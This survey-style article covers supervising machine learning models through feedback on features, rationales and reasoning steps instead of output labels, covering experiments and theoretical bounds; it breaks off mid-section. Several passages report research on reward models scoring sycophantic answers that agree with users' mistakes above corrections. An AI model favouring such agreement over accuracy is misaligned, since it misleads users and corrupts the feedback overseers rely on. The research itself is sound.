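# Supervising AI Through Feedback on Features and Reasons Instead of Outputs

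## What feedback on features and reasons is

Most people who supervise a machine learning system look at an input, such as a photograph or a question, and give an output label, which may be the correct class, a score, or a choice between two answers. In feature feedback, a person instead looks at features, which are properties of the input that a model could use, and marks which should count towards the output and which should not. A person can also give feedback on the reasons for an answer, or on the steps that led to it, which is closely related. The hope is that these kinds of feedback can reduce the number of labeled examples needed and keep a model from reaching right answers by a rule that later fails.

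### Two rules that fit every label

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, built a toy data set in which the output labels do not determine which rule a model should learn. They generated five-by-five-pixel images in four colors and sorted them into two classes. In every image of class 1, the four corner pixels share a color, and the three middle pixels of the top row all differ in color. In class 2, neither condition holds. A classifier can reach perfect accuracy by checking the corners alone or the top row alone. More such images would not help, because each would also meet both conditions or neither.

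If the person training the network intends the top-row rule, the corners are a spurious feature, meaning that they go with the right output in the training data but not in general. When Ross and colleagues trained a small neural network on the output labels alone, it consistently learned the corner rule across random restarts. They then supplied one feature label, "the corners are irrelevant". To enforce it, they computed how much a slight change to each pixel would shift the output, and penalized this sensitivity at the corners. The network switched to the top-row rule. Although the label expresses a single judgment, it had to be attached to about 1,000 images, 5% of the data, or to 50 images if every training batch included some of them.

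An output label could also separate the two rules if someone drew an image on which they disagree, such as one with matching corners and a top row of one color. But whoever draws that image already suspects that the corners matter, so they are still supplying knowledge about the feature, only through the image.

Real data sets have the same ambiguity. Ross and colleagues describe a hospital model that predicted readmission for pneumonia patients and treated asthma as a sign of lower risk. Asthma raises the risk, but the patients with asthma had received better care, so their recorded outcomes were better. A doctor checking the labels one by one would have found nothing wrong with them, but could have objected at once after seeing how the model used asthma.

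### The forms of feedback

*Learning from discriminative feature feedback* (Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues, 2018) gives an everyday example. A digital assistant asks whether a viewer liked a film. The viewer says yes, which is an output label, and adds that they like the actor John Hurt. The actor is a feature of the film, and knowing that the viewer likes him may help the assistant choose its next recommendation far more than the "yes" does.

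Annotators most often mark what is relevant. In a negative film review, they might highlight "underwhelming" or "worst film since Johnny English", two examples from *Practical Benefits of Feature Feedback Under Distribution Shift* (Katakkar, Wang and colleagues, 2021). A passage or image region marked as the reason for a label is called a rationale, and it applies to only one input. A feature label can also apply to a whole task, so that a person needs to give it only once. For example, someone might state that the word "filibuster" indicates the class "politics" in any document.

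A person can also mark a feature as one to ignore, like the corners above. People do this without being asked. In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (2020), annotators saw which features had influenced a model's predictions, and some objected to its use of race and gender. One commented, "not sure why females would be rated negatively".

Discriminative feature feedback comes only after a mistake. The teacher corrects the prediction and names a feature that separates the new case from the case the learner compared it to, such as "lives in water" for a seahorse that the learner had compared to a horse.

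A stated reason is an explanation in ordinary language of why an output is right, wrong or preferred. "The argument lacks evidence" is an example from *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of the feedback that developers give to language models. A stated reason can name a feature that nobody had listed beforehand, but a person or another model has to turn it into a training signal.

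People can also give feedback on the model's own workings. Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a person can judge each step, for example by marking a line that drops a minus sign even though the final number happens to be right. This is called process supervision, whereas outcome supervision judges only the final answer. Written reasoning may not reflect what actually produced the answer, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

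Feedback on an internal feature judges what happens inside the network rather than the text it produces. A network turns its input into a long series of numbers called activations, and some directions among them correspond to recognizable concepts. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) describes one use, in which a developer trains a simple classifier to detect from the activations whether an answer agrees with the user's stated belief, then subtracts that signal from the score used in training.

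### Training from human preferences

For language models the usual output label is a choice between two answers. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow instructions. They then collect human choices between pairs of answers and fit a reward model to them, which is a second model that gives any answer a score. Finally they train the language model to produce answers that score highly. The fitting step usually rests on a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model:

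$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ and $y'$ are the two answers and $r$ is the score. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a two-point lead gives about 88%. A statistical treatment with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), points out that this is ordinary supervised learning with the choices as labels, and that the choices determine only the differences between scores. Two answers may differ in accuracy, length, tone and agreement with the user at once. As in the earlier example of the corners and the top row, the annotator's choice yields one comparison without showing how much each difference contributed to it.

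Sample complexity is the number of labeled examples a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. Label noise is error in the labels, which can be random or systematic. Random errors tend to average out as labels accumulate, but systematic errors bias the learner in a consistent direction, so more data with the same errors reinforces the bias.

The effect of labeling errors also depends on which labels are wrong. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained reward models on preference data after swapping some of the labels. Randomly swapping about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between preferred and rejected answers in a small model, while a larger model took 33%. Swapping 30% of the labels left almost no signal when the swaps were among the closest calls, but left it largely intact when they were among the clearest cases. The usual check, accuracy at picking the preferred answer,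 would miss much of this damage. Randomly swapping 10% of the labels lowered the small model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets later. In another experiment, Ross and colleagues put a gray patch in a corner of each image of a handwritten digit. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Without patches, it had scored 98% in training and 96% on the test.

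### Origins in document retrieval

Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato (2025), in *Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes*, trace the idea to a 1990 study of document search. Search systems of the time used relevance feedback, in which a user marked the retrieved documents that were relevant and the system added the words in those documents to the query. Croft and Das (1990), in *Experiments with Query Acquisition and Use in Document Retrieval Systems*, called this "a very crude way" to identify what interests the user, because a relevant document also contains many words unrelated to the request.

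They asked 20 people, nearly all of them students of computing or engineering, to write a query for a collection of computer science abstracts, underline its important words, rate their importance and list related words. With this information the share of relevant documents among the top ten rose by 30%, to 0.48. Twelve of the queries did better and the other eight did no worse. In a second round, users judged the retrieved documents and also marked the interesting words in them. Starting from the same enriched query, the system reached 0.38 when it added only the marked words and 0.23 when it added every word from the relevant documents. (These figures are lower than 0.48 partly because the second round left out documents already found.)

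That gap may partly reflect an unusually weak baseline. Earlier researchers had found that adding every word worked very well, and Croft and Das could not explain why it did badly for them. Regardless of the baseline, only 35% of the related words that users supplied appeared in the relevant documents, so no method of processing those documents could have recovered the rest. Eleven of the 20 people reported some difficulty with the form used to collect this extra knowledge, though Croft and Das did not measure how long it took them.

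### Errors in judgments of outputs

In 1990, Croft and Das wanted better search results, and they expected the improvement to outweigh the extra effort they asked of users. The newer motive is to avoid the systematic errors in human judgments of outputs, which training passes on to the model. *Cognitive Science*, part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, lists limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots among the sources of these errors. Two errors are especially well documented. According to research collected in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), annotators favor longer answers and reward sycophancy, which is agreement with the user at the expense of accuracy.

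Shapira and colleagues measured how often reward models favor responses that agree with a user's mistake. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's reply, generated 64 responses that went along with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing responses scored higher on average. Picking the top-scoring response from a larger pool made agreement with the error more frequent on those prompts and rarer on the others. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) write in *From Constitutions to Control* that a preference label shows which response people prefer "but not why". They build the reward from separately scored behaviors, so that a person who finds that sycophancy raises the reward can penalize it specifically.

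Feedback on features and reasons can have these errors too. A label marking a feature as one to ignore can be wrong. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites work in which two methods of removing the preference for length lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failures on prompts where people had good reason to want the longer answer. People can also be unreliable about their own reasons. Wu asked 50 annotators to choose between two AI answers and explain the choice, but on some trials secretly showed them the rejected answer as the one they had picked. In 91% of 200 such trials, they did not object. One annotator praised the substituted answer as specific and accurate, although it contained factual errors. Ordinary annotation involves no such swap, so 91% is not an error rate for stated reasons, but the result does show that a fluent reason is weak evidence of why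 someone made a choice.

### How to compare the two kinds of feedback

The simplest measure is the gain per label, meaning how much more accurate a model becomes with the same number of labeled examples, or how many fewer examples it needs for the same accuracy. This measure overstates the benefit of feature feedback if a feature label takes longer to give than an output label. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that a teacher can add a feature "at little extra cost". That is plausible for a remark about an actor, but much less so for highlighting every relevant phrase in a long review. The gain per minute of annotator time is a fairer measure, because the annotator could have spent those minutes labeling more outputs.

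Accuracy also needs to be measured on both familiar and shifted data. Katakkar and colleagues trained a language model called ELECTRA to classify film reviews as positive or negative, with and without rationales. On further film reviews from the same source, one of their methods scored 93.1% with rationales and 93.2% without. On Yelp reviews, which the model had not trained on, it scored 94.7% with rationales and 79.0% without. A test on familiar data alone would have shown no benefit from the rationales. The gain also depends on the task, and rationales did not help on either kind of data when the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another.

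How a study measures the value of feedback can determine which kind looks most useful. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* reports that simple choices between answers already carry most of the information needed to recover people's overall preference, and that written comments add only a modest amount. But an overall preference is itself a judgment of outputs, so the comparison doesn't show whether comments would help a model avoid a spurious feature that the preferences share.

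Most studies use feature labels in addition to output labels, not instead of them. Ross and colleagues kept every output label and added a penalty. In Dasgupta and colleagues' protocol, the teacher supplies the correct class along with the feature, and Katakkar's experiments added rationales to labeled reviews. One exception is a 2009 method, described in *Learning Using 1-Local Membership Queries* (2015), in which people label words instead of documents. Another is *Learning from Labeled Features for Document Filtering* (2014), in which users picked out features before the system had a single relevant document to learn from, and the feedback was useful. A second round seems to have added little, and one of two proposed explanations is that feature labels lose their value once a few documents have labels. If so, feature feedback mainly helps a learner get started. A real test of whether feature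 feedback can replace output labels would give one group of annotators only outputs to judge and another only features, for the same length of time, but few such tests exist.

Mathematical proofs can show how many examples or mistakes a feature label saves under stated assumptions, but not whether real annotators meet those assumptions. Timed studies of annotators test this by measuring how fast people give feature labels and how often they get them wrong. Controlled training experiments show whether a model changes its behavior in response to the labels, though often, as with the corner pixels, the experimenters wrote the labels themselves and knew they were correct.

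## Theory: how many examples correct feature labels can save

The proofs in this area assume that the teacher's feature labels are correct, like the label on the corner pixels. Some deal with the number of labeled examples a learner needs and others with the number of wrong predictions it makes while learning, but none deals with the annotator's time. The size of the saving also depends on the baseline, because some methods that use only output labels already work well even with thousands of irrelevant features.

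### A lighter penalty on marked features

A linear classifier multiplies each feature's value by a weight, adds up the results, and predicts one class if the sum is positive and the other if it is negative. With thousands of features (say, one for each word in a vocabulary) and only a few hundred labeled documents, many different sets of weights fit the labels by luck. The usual remedy is regularization, which adds a penalty on large weights to the error that training minimizes. A weight then grows only if this reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty.

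Poulis and Dasgupta (2017), in *Learning with feature feedback*, make the penalty lighter for features that an annotator has marked as relevant. If $R$ is the set of marked features and $w_j$ the weight on feature $j$, the penalty becomes

$$\|w\|_A^2 = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{j\in R} w_j^2 + \sum_{j\notin R} w_j^2, \qquad c > 1.$$

With $c = 100$, a weight on a marked feature is penalized a hundredth as much as the same weight on an unmarked feature. Multiplying every marked feature by $\sqrt{c} = 10$ and then training an ordinary classifier has the same effect, so the method needs no special software.

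To measure the benefit, they use a standard bound on how much worse a classifier can do on new data than on its training data. The main term in that bound is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the permitted classifiers could fit purely random labels. For $n$ training examples, Poulis and Dasgupta prove that it is at most

$$\|w^*\|_2 \cdot \max_x \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{c}\|x_o\|_2^2 + \|x_R\|_2^2}\cdot\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{n}}.$$

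Here $w^*$ is the classifier to be learned, $x_R$ is the part of an input that lies on the relevant features, and $x_o$ is the rest. Suppose $\|x_R\|^2 = 1$ and $\|x_o\|^2 = 99$, so nearly all of each input is irrelevant. Without feedback, $c = 1$ and the middle factor is $\sqrt{99+1} = 10$. With $c = 100$, it is $\sqrt{0.99+1}$, or about 1.4. The bound shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, so a learner without feedback would need about 50 times as many examples to get the same guarantee.

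The proof multiplies the size of $w^*$ by the size of the inputs. Under the new penalty, $w^*$ is $\sqrt{c}$ times smaller than before because all of its weights lie on marked features. The inputs are measured with the inverse weighting, so their marked part counts $\sqrt{c}$ times more and the rest counts as before. In the product, the two changes cancel for the marked part, and the unmarked part becomes $\sqrt{c}$ times smaller.

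This calculation assumes that the annotator marks every relevant feature. If they overlook one that carries a tenth of the squared weight and a tenth of $\|x_R\|^2$, the same calculation gives a factor of about 4.5 instead of 1.4. The saving then drops from 50 times to about five times, and no other choice of $c$ raises it much above six.

A smaller upper bound does not prove that the learner without feedback needs more examples. That requires a lower bound, which Ng (2004) provides in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*. With the ordinary squared (L2) penalty, the number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of irrelevant features, even if a single feature determines the class. But Ng also proves that the number of examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features under an L1 penalty,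 which adds up the absolute values of the weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. In a simulation with 100 training examples and one relevant feature, the L1 classifier's error stayed low as the number of features rose to 1,000, while the L2 classifier's error rapidly approached 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

This weakens the case for feature feedback in linear models. *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound* (Littlestone, 1988) mentions an earlier proposal by Valiant for a knowledgeable teacher who points out the relevant attributes. It then gives an algorithm that needs no such teacher and whose number of mistakes grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant attributes. Someone who expects few features to matter can therefore get much of the 50-fold saving without feature feedback, by choosing a method designed for that case. Feature feedback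 may help neural networks more. Ng's unfavorable result also covers multilayer networks trained in the usual way from a symmetric random start, though it shows only that some problem is this hard for them, and typical problems may be easier.

The advantage also fades as labeled data accumulates. Suppose $\|w^*\| = 1$ in the example above. With 1,000 examples, the complexity term adds 0.89 to the error bound without feedback and 0.13 with it. With 100,000 examples, it adds 0.089 and 0.013. In Poulis and Dasgupta's simulations, where a program marked words associated with the correct class, the marks similarly helped most when labels were scarce. Generous marking, which included words that pointed to the right class only half the time, did some harm once labels were plentiful. Poulis and Dasgupta suggest moving $c$ back towards 1 as the data grows.

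### Marking topics instead of words

A lighter penalty on "filibuster" affects few documents, because the word is rare even in political writing. Poulis and Dasgupta's other model extends the mark to a whole topic, a group of words that tend to occur together. Software can find these topics in unlabeled text. There are $T$ topics and $k$ possible labels, and each document is a mixture of topics. The topics in a set $P$ are predictive, which means each points to one label, while the others are too general to point to any. The model assumes that each document gets the label of one of its predictive topics, drawn at random with probability proportional to the topic's share of the document. The learner has to work out which topics are predictive and which label each one predicts.

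Doing this from output labels alone is NP-hard, even with two labels and even if the learner only needs some assignment under which the observed labels are possible. The proof turns 3SAT, a known NP-hard problem, into a topic problem. In 3SAT, one has to find true-or-false values that satisfy every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "$a$ or not-$b$ or $c$". For each variable $a$, Poulis and Dasgupta create two topics, one for $a$ and one for not-$a$, and a document split evenly between them. This document appears twice in the data, once with label 0 and once with label 1. Both labels are possible only if one topic has label 0 and the other has label 1, and this choice determines whether $a$ is true. For each clause, they add a document with label 1, split among the clause's three topics. At least one of those topics must then have label 1, so the clause holds. A fast method for labeling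 topics would therefore also solve 3SAT quickly.

With feature feedback, the learner can count instead of searching. The annotator labels each document and marks a word or two in it. The learner looks up which topics those words belong to in that document and, for each one, adds one to the count for that topic paired with the document's label. Once a topic has been counted $n_0$ times and a single label accounts for at least a fraction $\lambda$ of those counts, the learner assigns that label to the topic. The proof assumes that whenever the marks select a predictive topic, the correct label accompanies it with probability at least $2\lambda$, and any wrong label with probability at most $\lambda/2$. The threshold $\lambda$ lies between these two bounds, so the chance of a misleading count falls exponentially with $n_0$. To make an error unlikely across all $Tk$ pairs of topic and label,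 $n_0$ has to grow only with $\ln(Tk)$.

The annotator must also not keep avoiding any predictive topic. If the predictive topics are equally common, the learner then needs on the order of $|P|\ln(Tk)$ rounds, where a round is one labeled and marked document. With 200 topics and 20 labels, $\ln(Tk)$ is 8.3. With 2,000 topics it is 10.6, so ten times as many topics require only 28% more rounds if the number of predictive topics stays the same.

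An annotator can occasionally mark a misleading word without changing the result, as long as the same false association does not recur too often. But with $\lambda = 0.1$, the value Poulis and Dasgupta used in their experiments, and a 5% chance of any error, the proof requires about 680 tallies per topic on a data set with 200 topics and 20 labels. In the experiments they required only two, and the feedback still helped, so the theorem explains why counting works but is a poor guide to how many marks to collect.

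The hardness result concerns worst-case computing time on documents built to encode a puzzle, not the number of labels a learner needs. A learner with only output labels can also ignore the topic model and train a linear classifier, which may predict well without recovering which topic indicates which label.

### Learning what to recommend

A recommendation system chooses which articles to show and therefore which ones it learns about, whereas the annotators in the two settings above label whatever documents they receive. *Linear Bandits with Feature Feedback* (Oswal, Bhargava and Nowak, 2019) studies a system that recommends one article at a time and sees a rating for that article only. The expected rating is a weighted sum of the article's $d$ features, with unknown weights, only $k$ of which are nonzero. The system's regret is the total amount by which its choices fall short of the best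 available ones over $T$ rounds. To keep regret low, the system has to balance showing articles it predicts the user will like against showing articles whose ratings would improve its estimates of the weights.

A standard algorithm for this problem has regret on the order of $d\sqrt{T}$. Oswal and colleagues let the user also highlight words that influenced the rating, and their algorithm brings the regret down to the order of

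$$k\sqrt{T} + \frac{1}{p^2},$$

where $p$ is the smallest chance that a randomly chosen article contains a given relevant feature and the user highlights it. The algorithm does not need to know $k$ or $p$ in advance.

If $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, the main term is 100 times smaller with feature feedback, ignoring constants and logarithms. Bringing the average regret down to 0.1 per round takes about 100 million rounds at a rate of $d\sqrt{T}$, but about 10,000 at a rate of $k\sqrt{T}$.

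The algorithm shows random articles until the user highlights something. It then runs the standard method on only the highlighted features, adding new ones as the user highlights them. In round $t$ it also has a $1/\sqrt{t}$ chance of showing a random article, in case the user hasn't yet seen some relevant feature. Over $T$ rounds this produces on the order of $\sqrt{T}$ random articles, so they add no more regret than the main term does. Finding all the relevant features takes roughly $1/p$ random articles, which takes roughly $1/p^2$ rounds because random articles become less frequent over time. The proof assumes the worst possible regret in those early rounds and treats the rest as a problem with $k$ features. Any algorithm given the relevant features from the start would still have regret on the order of $k\sqrt{T}$, so the bound can't be improved much.

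The most important assumption is that $p$ is not too small. The extra term is about 100 at $p = 0.1$ but about 10,000 at $p = 0.01$, which is ten times the main term over the first 10,000 rounds in the example. The guarantee would be nearly worthless for a long time if an important feature appeared in only one article in a thousand, or if users seldom thought to highlight it.

As with linear classifiers, the advantage of feature feedback is smaller against algorithms that exploit sparsity, the fact that few features matter. Without any highlighting, these algorithms have regret on the order of $\sqrt{dkT}$ if they know $k$. In the example that is $100\sqrt{T}$, ten times the regret with feature feedback, and they need about a million rounds to reach an average regret of 0.1. If the articles' features are also favorably distributed, such algorithms can reach $k\log(d)\sqrt{T}$, about seven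 times the regret with feature feedback. Oswal and colleagues consider the extra conditions on the distribution often unrealistic.

Part of the gain is in memory and computation. On a collection of newsgroup posts with 47,781 word features, the standard algorithm would have had to store and repeatedly update a table of about 2.3 billion numbers, so Oswal and colleagues ran only their own algorithm. It did almost as well on this collection as on a version with 500 features.

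### Discriminative feature feedback

For recommendations, the main term depends on the number of relevant features but not on the number of irrelevant ones. For discriminative feature feedback, Dasgupta and colleagues prove a bound that does not depend on the number of features. In each round, the learner predicts a label for a new item and cites an earlier item with that label. For a seahorse, it might answer "mammal, like the horse". If the prediction is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that distinguishes the two items, such as "lives in water". Otherwise, the teacher gives no response.

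The proof assumes that all items fall into $m$ groups, such as land mammals, marine mammals and bony fish. The learner does not know the groups. All members of a group have the same label, and for any two groups with different labels, there is some feature that every member of one group has and no member of the other has. The teacher's answer must be such a feature. For example, "lives in water" is a valid answer for a seahorse and a horse because it separates bony fish from land mammals, even though it doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales also live in water.

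The learner keeps a list of rules, each built around one remembered example, and a default label taken from the first item it saw. When a new item satisfies a rule, the learner predicts that rule's label and cites its example. If the label is wrong, the learner adds a condition to the rule that excludes the new item. When no rule applies, the learner predicts the default label, and if that is wrong, it creates a new rule from the feature the teacher names.

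Dasgupta and colleagues ran the algorithm on a data set of 101 animals with 21 yes-or-no features and seven labels. The first animal was a frog, so the default label was "amphibian". The learner's handling of the sea snake shows both kinds of correction:

| Animal | Prediction | Correction | Change to the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Herring | Amphibian, like the frog | Fish: no legs | New rule: no legs → fish |
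| Sea snake | Fish, like the herring | Reptile: no fins | Herring's rule becomes: no legs and fins → fish |
| Sea snake, again | Amphibian, like the frog | Reptile: tail | New rule: tail → reptile |
| Newt | Reptile, like the sea snake | Amphibian: has legs | Sea snake's rule becomes: tail and no legs → reptile |

The learner got the sea snake wrong twice because the first correction only repaired the herring's rule and did not create one for reptiles. It made 14 mistakes in total and ended with eight rules containing 14 conditions. The eight rules and the frog imply at least nine groups. The bound for nine groups is 81 mistakes, so this run stayed far below the worst case. A program acted as the teacher, picking a random feature that separated the two animals, so the run provides no evidence about human teachers. Dasgupta and colleagues did not run a learner with only output labels on the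 same animals, so the experiment does not show how many mistakes the features saved.

The learner makes at most $m^2$ mistakes because each mistake adds exactly one condition to its list of rules, and the list can hold at most $m$ rules with at most $m$ conditions each. Every condition in a rule comes from the teacher and holds for the whole group of the rule's example, so every member of that group satisfies the rule. The learner creates a rule only for an item that satisfies no existing rule, so it never creates two rules for the same group, and $m$ groups give at most $m$ rules. A rule starts with one condition, and each later condition excludes an entire other group. There are $m-1$ other groups, so a rule has at most $m$ conditions.

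The bound would be the same with 21 features, a million or infinitely many. It improves if the teacher repeats themselves. A teacher who uses only $q$ different features limits the mistakes to $qm$, so with 50 groups and 10 features the maximum is 500 rather than 2,500. Without such a restriction, Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, prove that every algorithm makes on the order of $m^2$ mistakes in the worst case, even with a perfect teacher. (Most of their paper deals with teachers who make errors.)

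The result is useful only if $m$ is small compared with the number of items. Putting each item in its own group always satisfies the assumptions, but then the learner never generalizes. A small $m$ is plausible when a modest decision tree could sort the items through a sequence of yes-or-no questions. Each endpoint of the tree is then a group, and the question where the paths to two endpoints split is the feature that separates them.

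### One mistake or no limit

Rules of this form, a list of alternatives each made of several conditions, are computationally hard to learn from output labels alone. Like the topic model result, this concerns computing time. Bar Oz and colleagues show that the gap can also appear in the number of mistakes, even if the learner has unlimited computing power.

Bar Oz and colleagues allow any set of possible teachers, where a teacher consists of a labeling rule and a choice of feature for every pair of items the learner might confuse. For each such set, they define a discriminative feature feedback dimension, which is the largest number of mistakes an opponent can force, whatever the learner predicts and cites. The opponent chooses the items and corrections as the learner goes along. The only constraint is that at least one possible teacher would have given the same answers. Bar Oz and colleagues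 prove that the best deterministic learner makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case. The corresponding quantity for output labels alone is the Littlestone dimension.

In their example, each item is an infinite string of zeros and ones, and each feature is the digit at one position. The label is the digit at a single secret position. Before the first round, the learner knows that the string of all zeros has label 0 and the string of all ones has label 1.

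With feature feedback, the learner predicts 0 and cites the all-zeros string until it makes a mistake, which happens on the first item with label 1. The teacher must then explain how that item differs from the all-zeros string, and each teacher in this set does so by naming the secret position. The learner now knows the complete rule and makes no more mistakes, so the dimension is 1.

With output labels alone, the opponent presents the string 010101…. If the learner predicts 1, the opponent says the label is 0, which leaves the odd-numbered positions as candidates. If the learner predicts 0, the opponent says 1, which leaves the even-numbered ones. Infinitely many candidates survive either way. The opponent then presents a string whose digits alternate along the surviving positions and contradicts the learner again. The opponent can repeat this forever, so no finite number of mistakes is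 enough for the learner to find the right position.

The infinite gap depends on having infinitely many features. For a finite number $N$ of features, Littlestone describes a simple method that uses output labels alone. The learner keeps every position that agrees with the labels so far and predicts the output that most of those positions imply. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining positions, so the learner makes at most $\log_2 N$ mistakes, which is 9 for 1,000 features and 19 for a million. Reducing 19 mistakes to one is still a good saving, but a much smaller one than in the infinite case.

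The example also depends on which feature the teacher picks. A typical string with label 1 differs from all zeros at many positions, and any of them would be a true answer to how the two strings differ. The teacher in the example names the position that determines the label, which reveals the entire rule. At the other extreme, Bar Oz and colleagues consider a teacher who names only the feature "is this particular item". This answer also truthfully separates the new item from every earlier one, but they prove that it saves no mistakes compared with output labels.

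### Pointing to the first wrong step

Xu, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*, extend this kind of comparison to feedback in ordinary language. One of their examples is a reasoning problem with $L$ steps, where each step has $s$ options and only one sequence is correct. The learner proposes complete solutions and receives feedback on each. The measure of difficulty is the length of the longest series of attempts in which the earlier feedback never determines the next attempt's score. The table gives the order of magnitude of this length for four kinds of feedback, and its value, ignoring constant factors, for five steps with ten options each.

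| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty | Ten options, five steps |
|---|---|---|
| Whether all steps are correct | $s^L$ | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | $sL$ | 50 |
| A correction of the first wrong step | $L$ | 5 |
| The full solution | constant | 1 |

If the feedback is only pass or fail, each failed attempt rules out just one sequence, so the learner may have to try them all. If the feedback identifies the first wrong step, the learner can keep the steps before it and try only the ten options at that step. It can then solve the five steps one at a time instead of searching through every combination. The feedback in the next two rows of the table saves more, but partly because the teacher is supplying parts of the answer.

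These figures assume that the learner can tell which solutions the feedback rules out, that any errors in the feedback do not favor a false solution over the true one, and that the learner starts with no information about which options are plausible. A trained language model already has much of this information, so it should need far fewer than 100,000 attempts with pass-or-fail feedback, and the advantage of locating the error should be correspondingly smaller.

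### What the teacher and the learner must supply

These savings depend on someone being able to name a feature that matters. Dasgupta and colleagues make this condition easy to meet in theory by letting any combination of features count as a single feature. But a human teacher would have to find the combination and put it into words while correcting a mistake.

The teacher also has to know which distinguishing feature is the right one. Both "has a curled tail" and "lives in water" separate a seahorse from a horse. But if the learner adds "no curled tail" to the horse's rule, the rule still includes trout, so the learner will need another correction. The $m^2$ bound assumes that the teacher thinks in terms of groups and picks the more general feature. Most of the words that five annotators marked for Poulis and Dasgupta were good predictors of the class, so people may often do something like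 this.

Finally, the learner must be able to use the feature as the teacher meant it. The animal data has a column for "backbone", and a table of word counts has one for "filibuster", so a mark on either is unambiguous. Poulis and Dasgupta point out that images are harder. Someone who clicks on a robin's breast to explain why the bird is a robin may mean its color, its shape or some larger part of the bird. A neural network that takes in raw pixels or text has no column for "lives in water" or "the corners match", so a developer has to turn the label into something training can use, such as the penalty that Ross and colleagues applied to the corner pixels. None of these proofs guarantees that the network will then stop using the feature.

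## Theory: what wrong feature labels cost

An annotator can get feature labels wrong in three ways: leaving a relevant feature unmarked, marking an irrelevant one by accident, or marking the same irrelevant feature repeatedly because they misunderstand the task. How much harm each error does depends on how the learner uses marks. A learner that counts marks can recover from accidental ones but not from a repeated misunderstanding. If the learner instead acts on every mark immediately, even one accidental mark can do harm.

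### Wrong marks in a linear classifier

In the earlier example of Poulis and Dasgupta's lighter penalty, $c$ was 100 and the relevant features made up only 1 of each input's squared length of 100. Wrong marks change the saving as follows:

| Features marked | Examples needed for the same guarantee, compared with no feedback |
|---|---|
| All relevant features and no others | 50 times fewer |
| All relevant features, plus irrelevant ones that make up 10 of the other 99 | 8 times fewer |
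| Every feature | The same number |
| No relevant features, only irrelevant ones that make up 10 of the other 99 | 11 times more |

Marking irrelevant features as relevant can cancel the benefit of feedback, but the guarantee becomes worse than with no feedback only if a relevant feature goes unmarked. The lighter penalty on marked features then favors the wrong features over the right one.

The algorithm also never removes a mark, so a word that an annotator marks in one document keeps its lighter penalty in every later round. An annotator who marks one irrelevant word in every 20 documents will have lightened the penalty on up to 50 irrelevant words after 1,000 documents. The classifier can still learn from the output labels to give those words little weight, but it needs more labels to do so.

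A result from signal processing suggests what share of feature labels must be right. *Recovering Compressively Sampled Signals Using Partial Support Information* (2010) deals with reconstructing a signal from few measurements when most of its entries are zero. The method reduces the L1 penalty on entries expected to be nonzero, and it works better than the ordinary L1 penalty if at least half of those expectations are correct. The theorem does not cover classifiers, so for them the 50% figure is only a rough guide.

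### Errors that counting can remove

In the topic model, the learner assigns a label to a topic only if the label makes up at least a fraction $\lambda$ of the topic's counts. Poulis and Dasgupta assume that wrong labels average at most $\lambda/2$.

Suppose there are 20 labels, $\lambda$ is 0.1, and one topic consists of words about dates, which predict nothing. If annotators accidentally mark these words equally often in every class, each label gets about 5% of the topic's counts. After 680 counts, a label will have about 34, but the learner would need to see 68 to assign that label to the topic. The chance that a particular label reaches 68 is at most about 1 in 80,000.

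Suppose the annotators believe that dates indicate politics, so 15% of the topic's counts come from political documents. After 680 counts, "politics" will have about 102, and the learner will almost certainly treat dates as evidence of politics.

The assumption is also harder to meet when there are few labels. Every mark on a general topic comes with some label, so with two labels, one of them must make up at least half of the topic's counts. With two or three labels, no value of $\lambda$ satisfies the assumption once annotators mark a general topic at all. The guarantee therefore covers a task such as sorting reviews into positive and negative only if annotators never mark a general topic.

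Leaving a topic unmarked mainly slows learning. If annotators mark a predictive topic half as often, the learner needs about twice as many documents to label it. But if they never mark it, the learner never labels it and ignores it when classifying new documents. The linear classifier can still learn from the output labels that an unmarked feature matters, because the feature keeps its ordinary penalty.

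Poulis and Dasgupta's study with five annotators contains an example of a shared misunderstanding. The annotators labeled 50 newsgroup posts from five classes and picked out words they thought indicated each post's class. For the Middle East politics class, a post containing a chosen word belonged to the class 98% of the time on average, compared with 74% for words not chosen. For the class of items for sale, the chosen words did worse than the others, at 63% against 76%, because some annotators confused these posts with posts about cars or computer graphics. Poulis and Dasgupta expect a larger pool of annotators to reduce the problem, and it would if only a few people were prone to this confusion. But if for-sale posts about cars look like car posts, new annotators will make the same error.

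### Treating errors as exceptions

In the error-free version of discriminative feature feedback, the learner changes a rule as soon as the teacher names a feature. Suppose the learner has compared a seahorse to a horse, and the teacher answers "smaller than a cat" instead of "lives in water". That feature distinguishes the two animals but not the groups they belong to. The learner would add "not smaller than a cat" to its rule for land mammals, which would then exclude mice.

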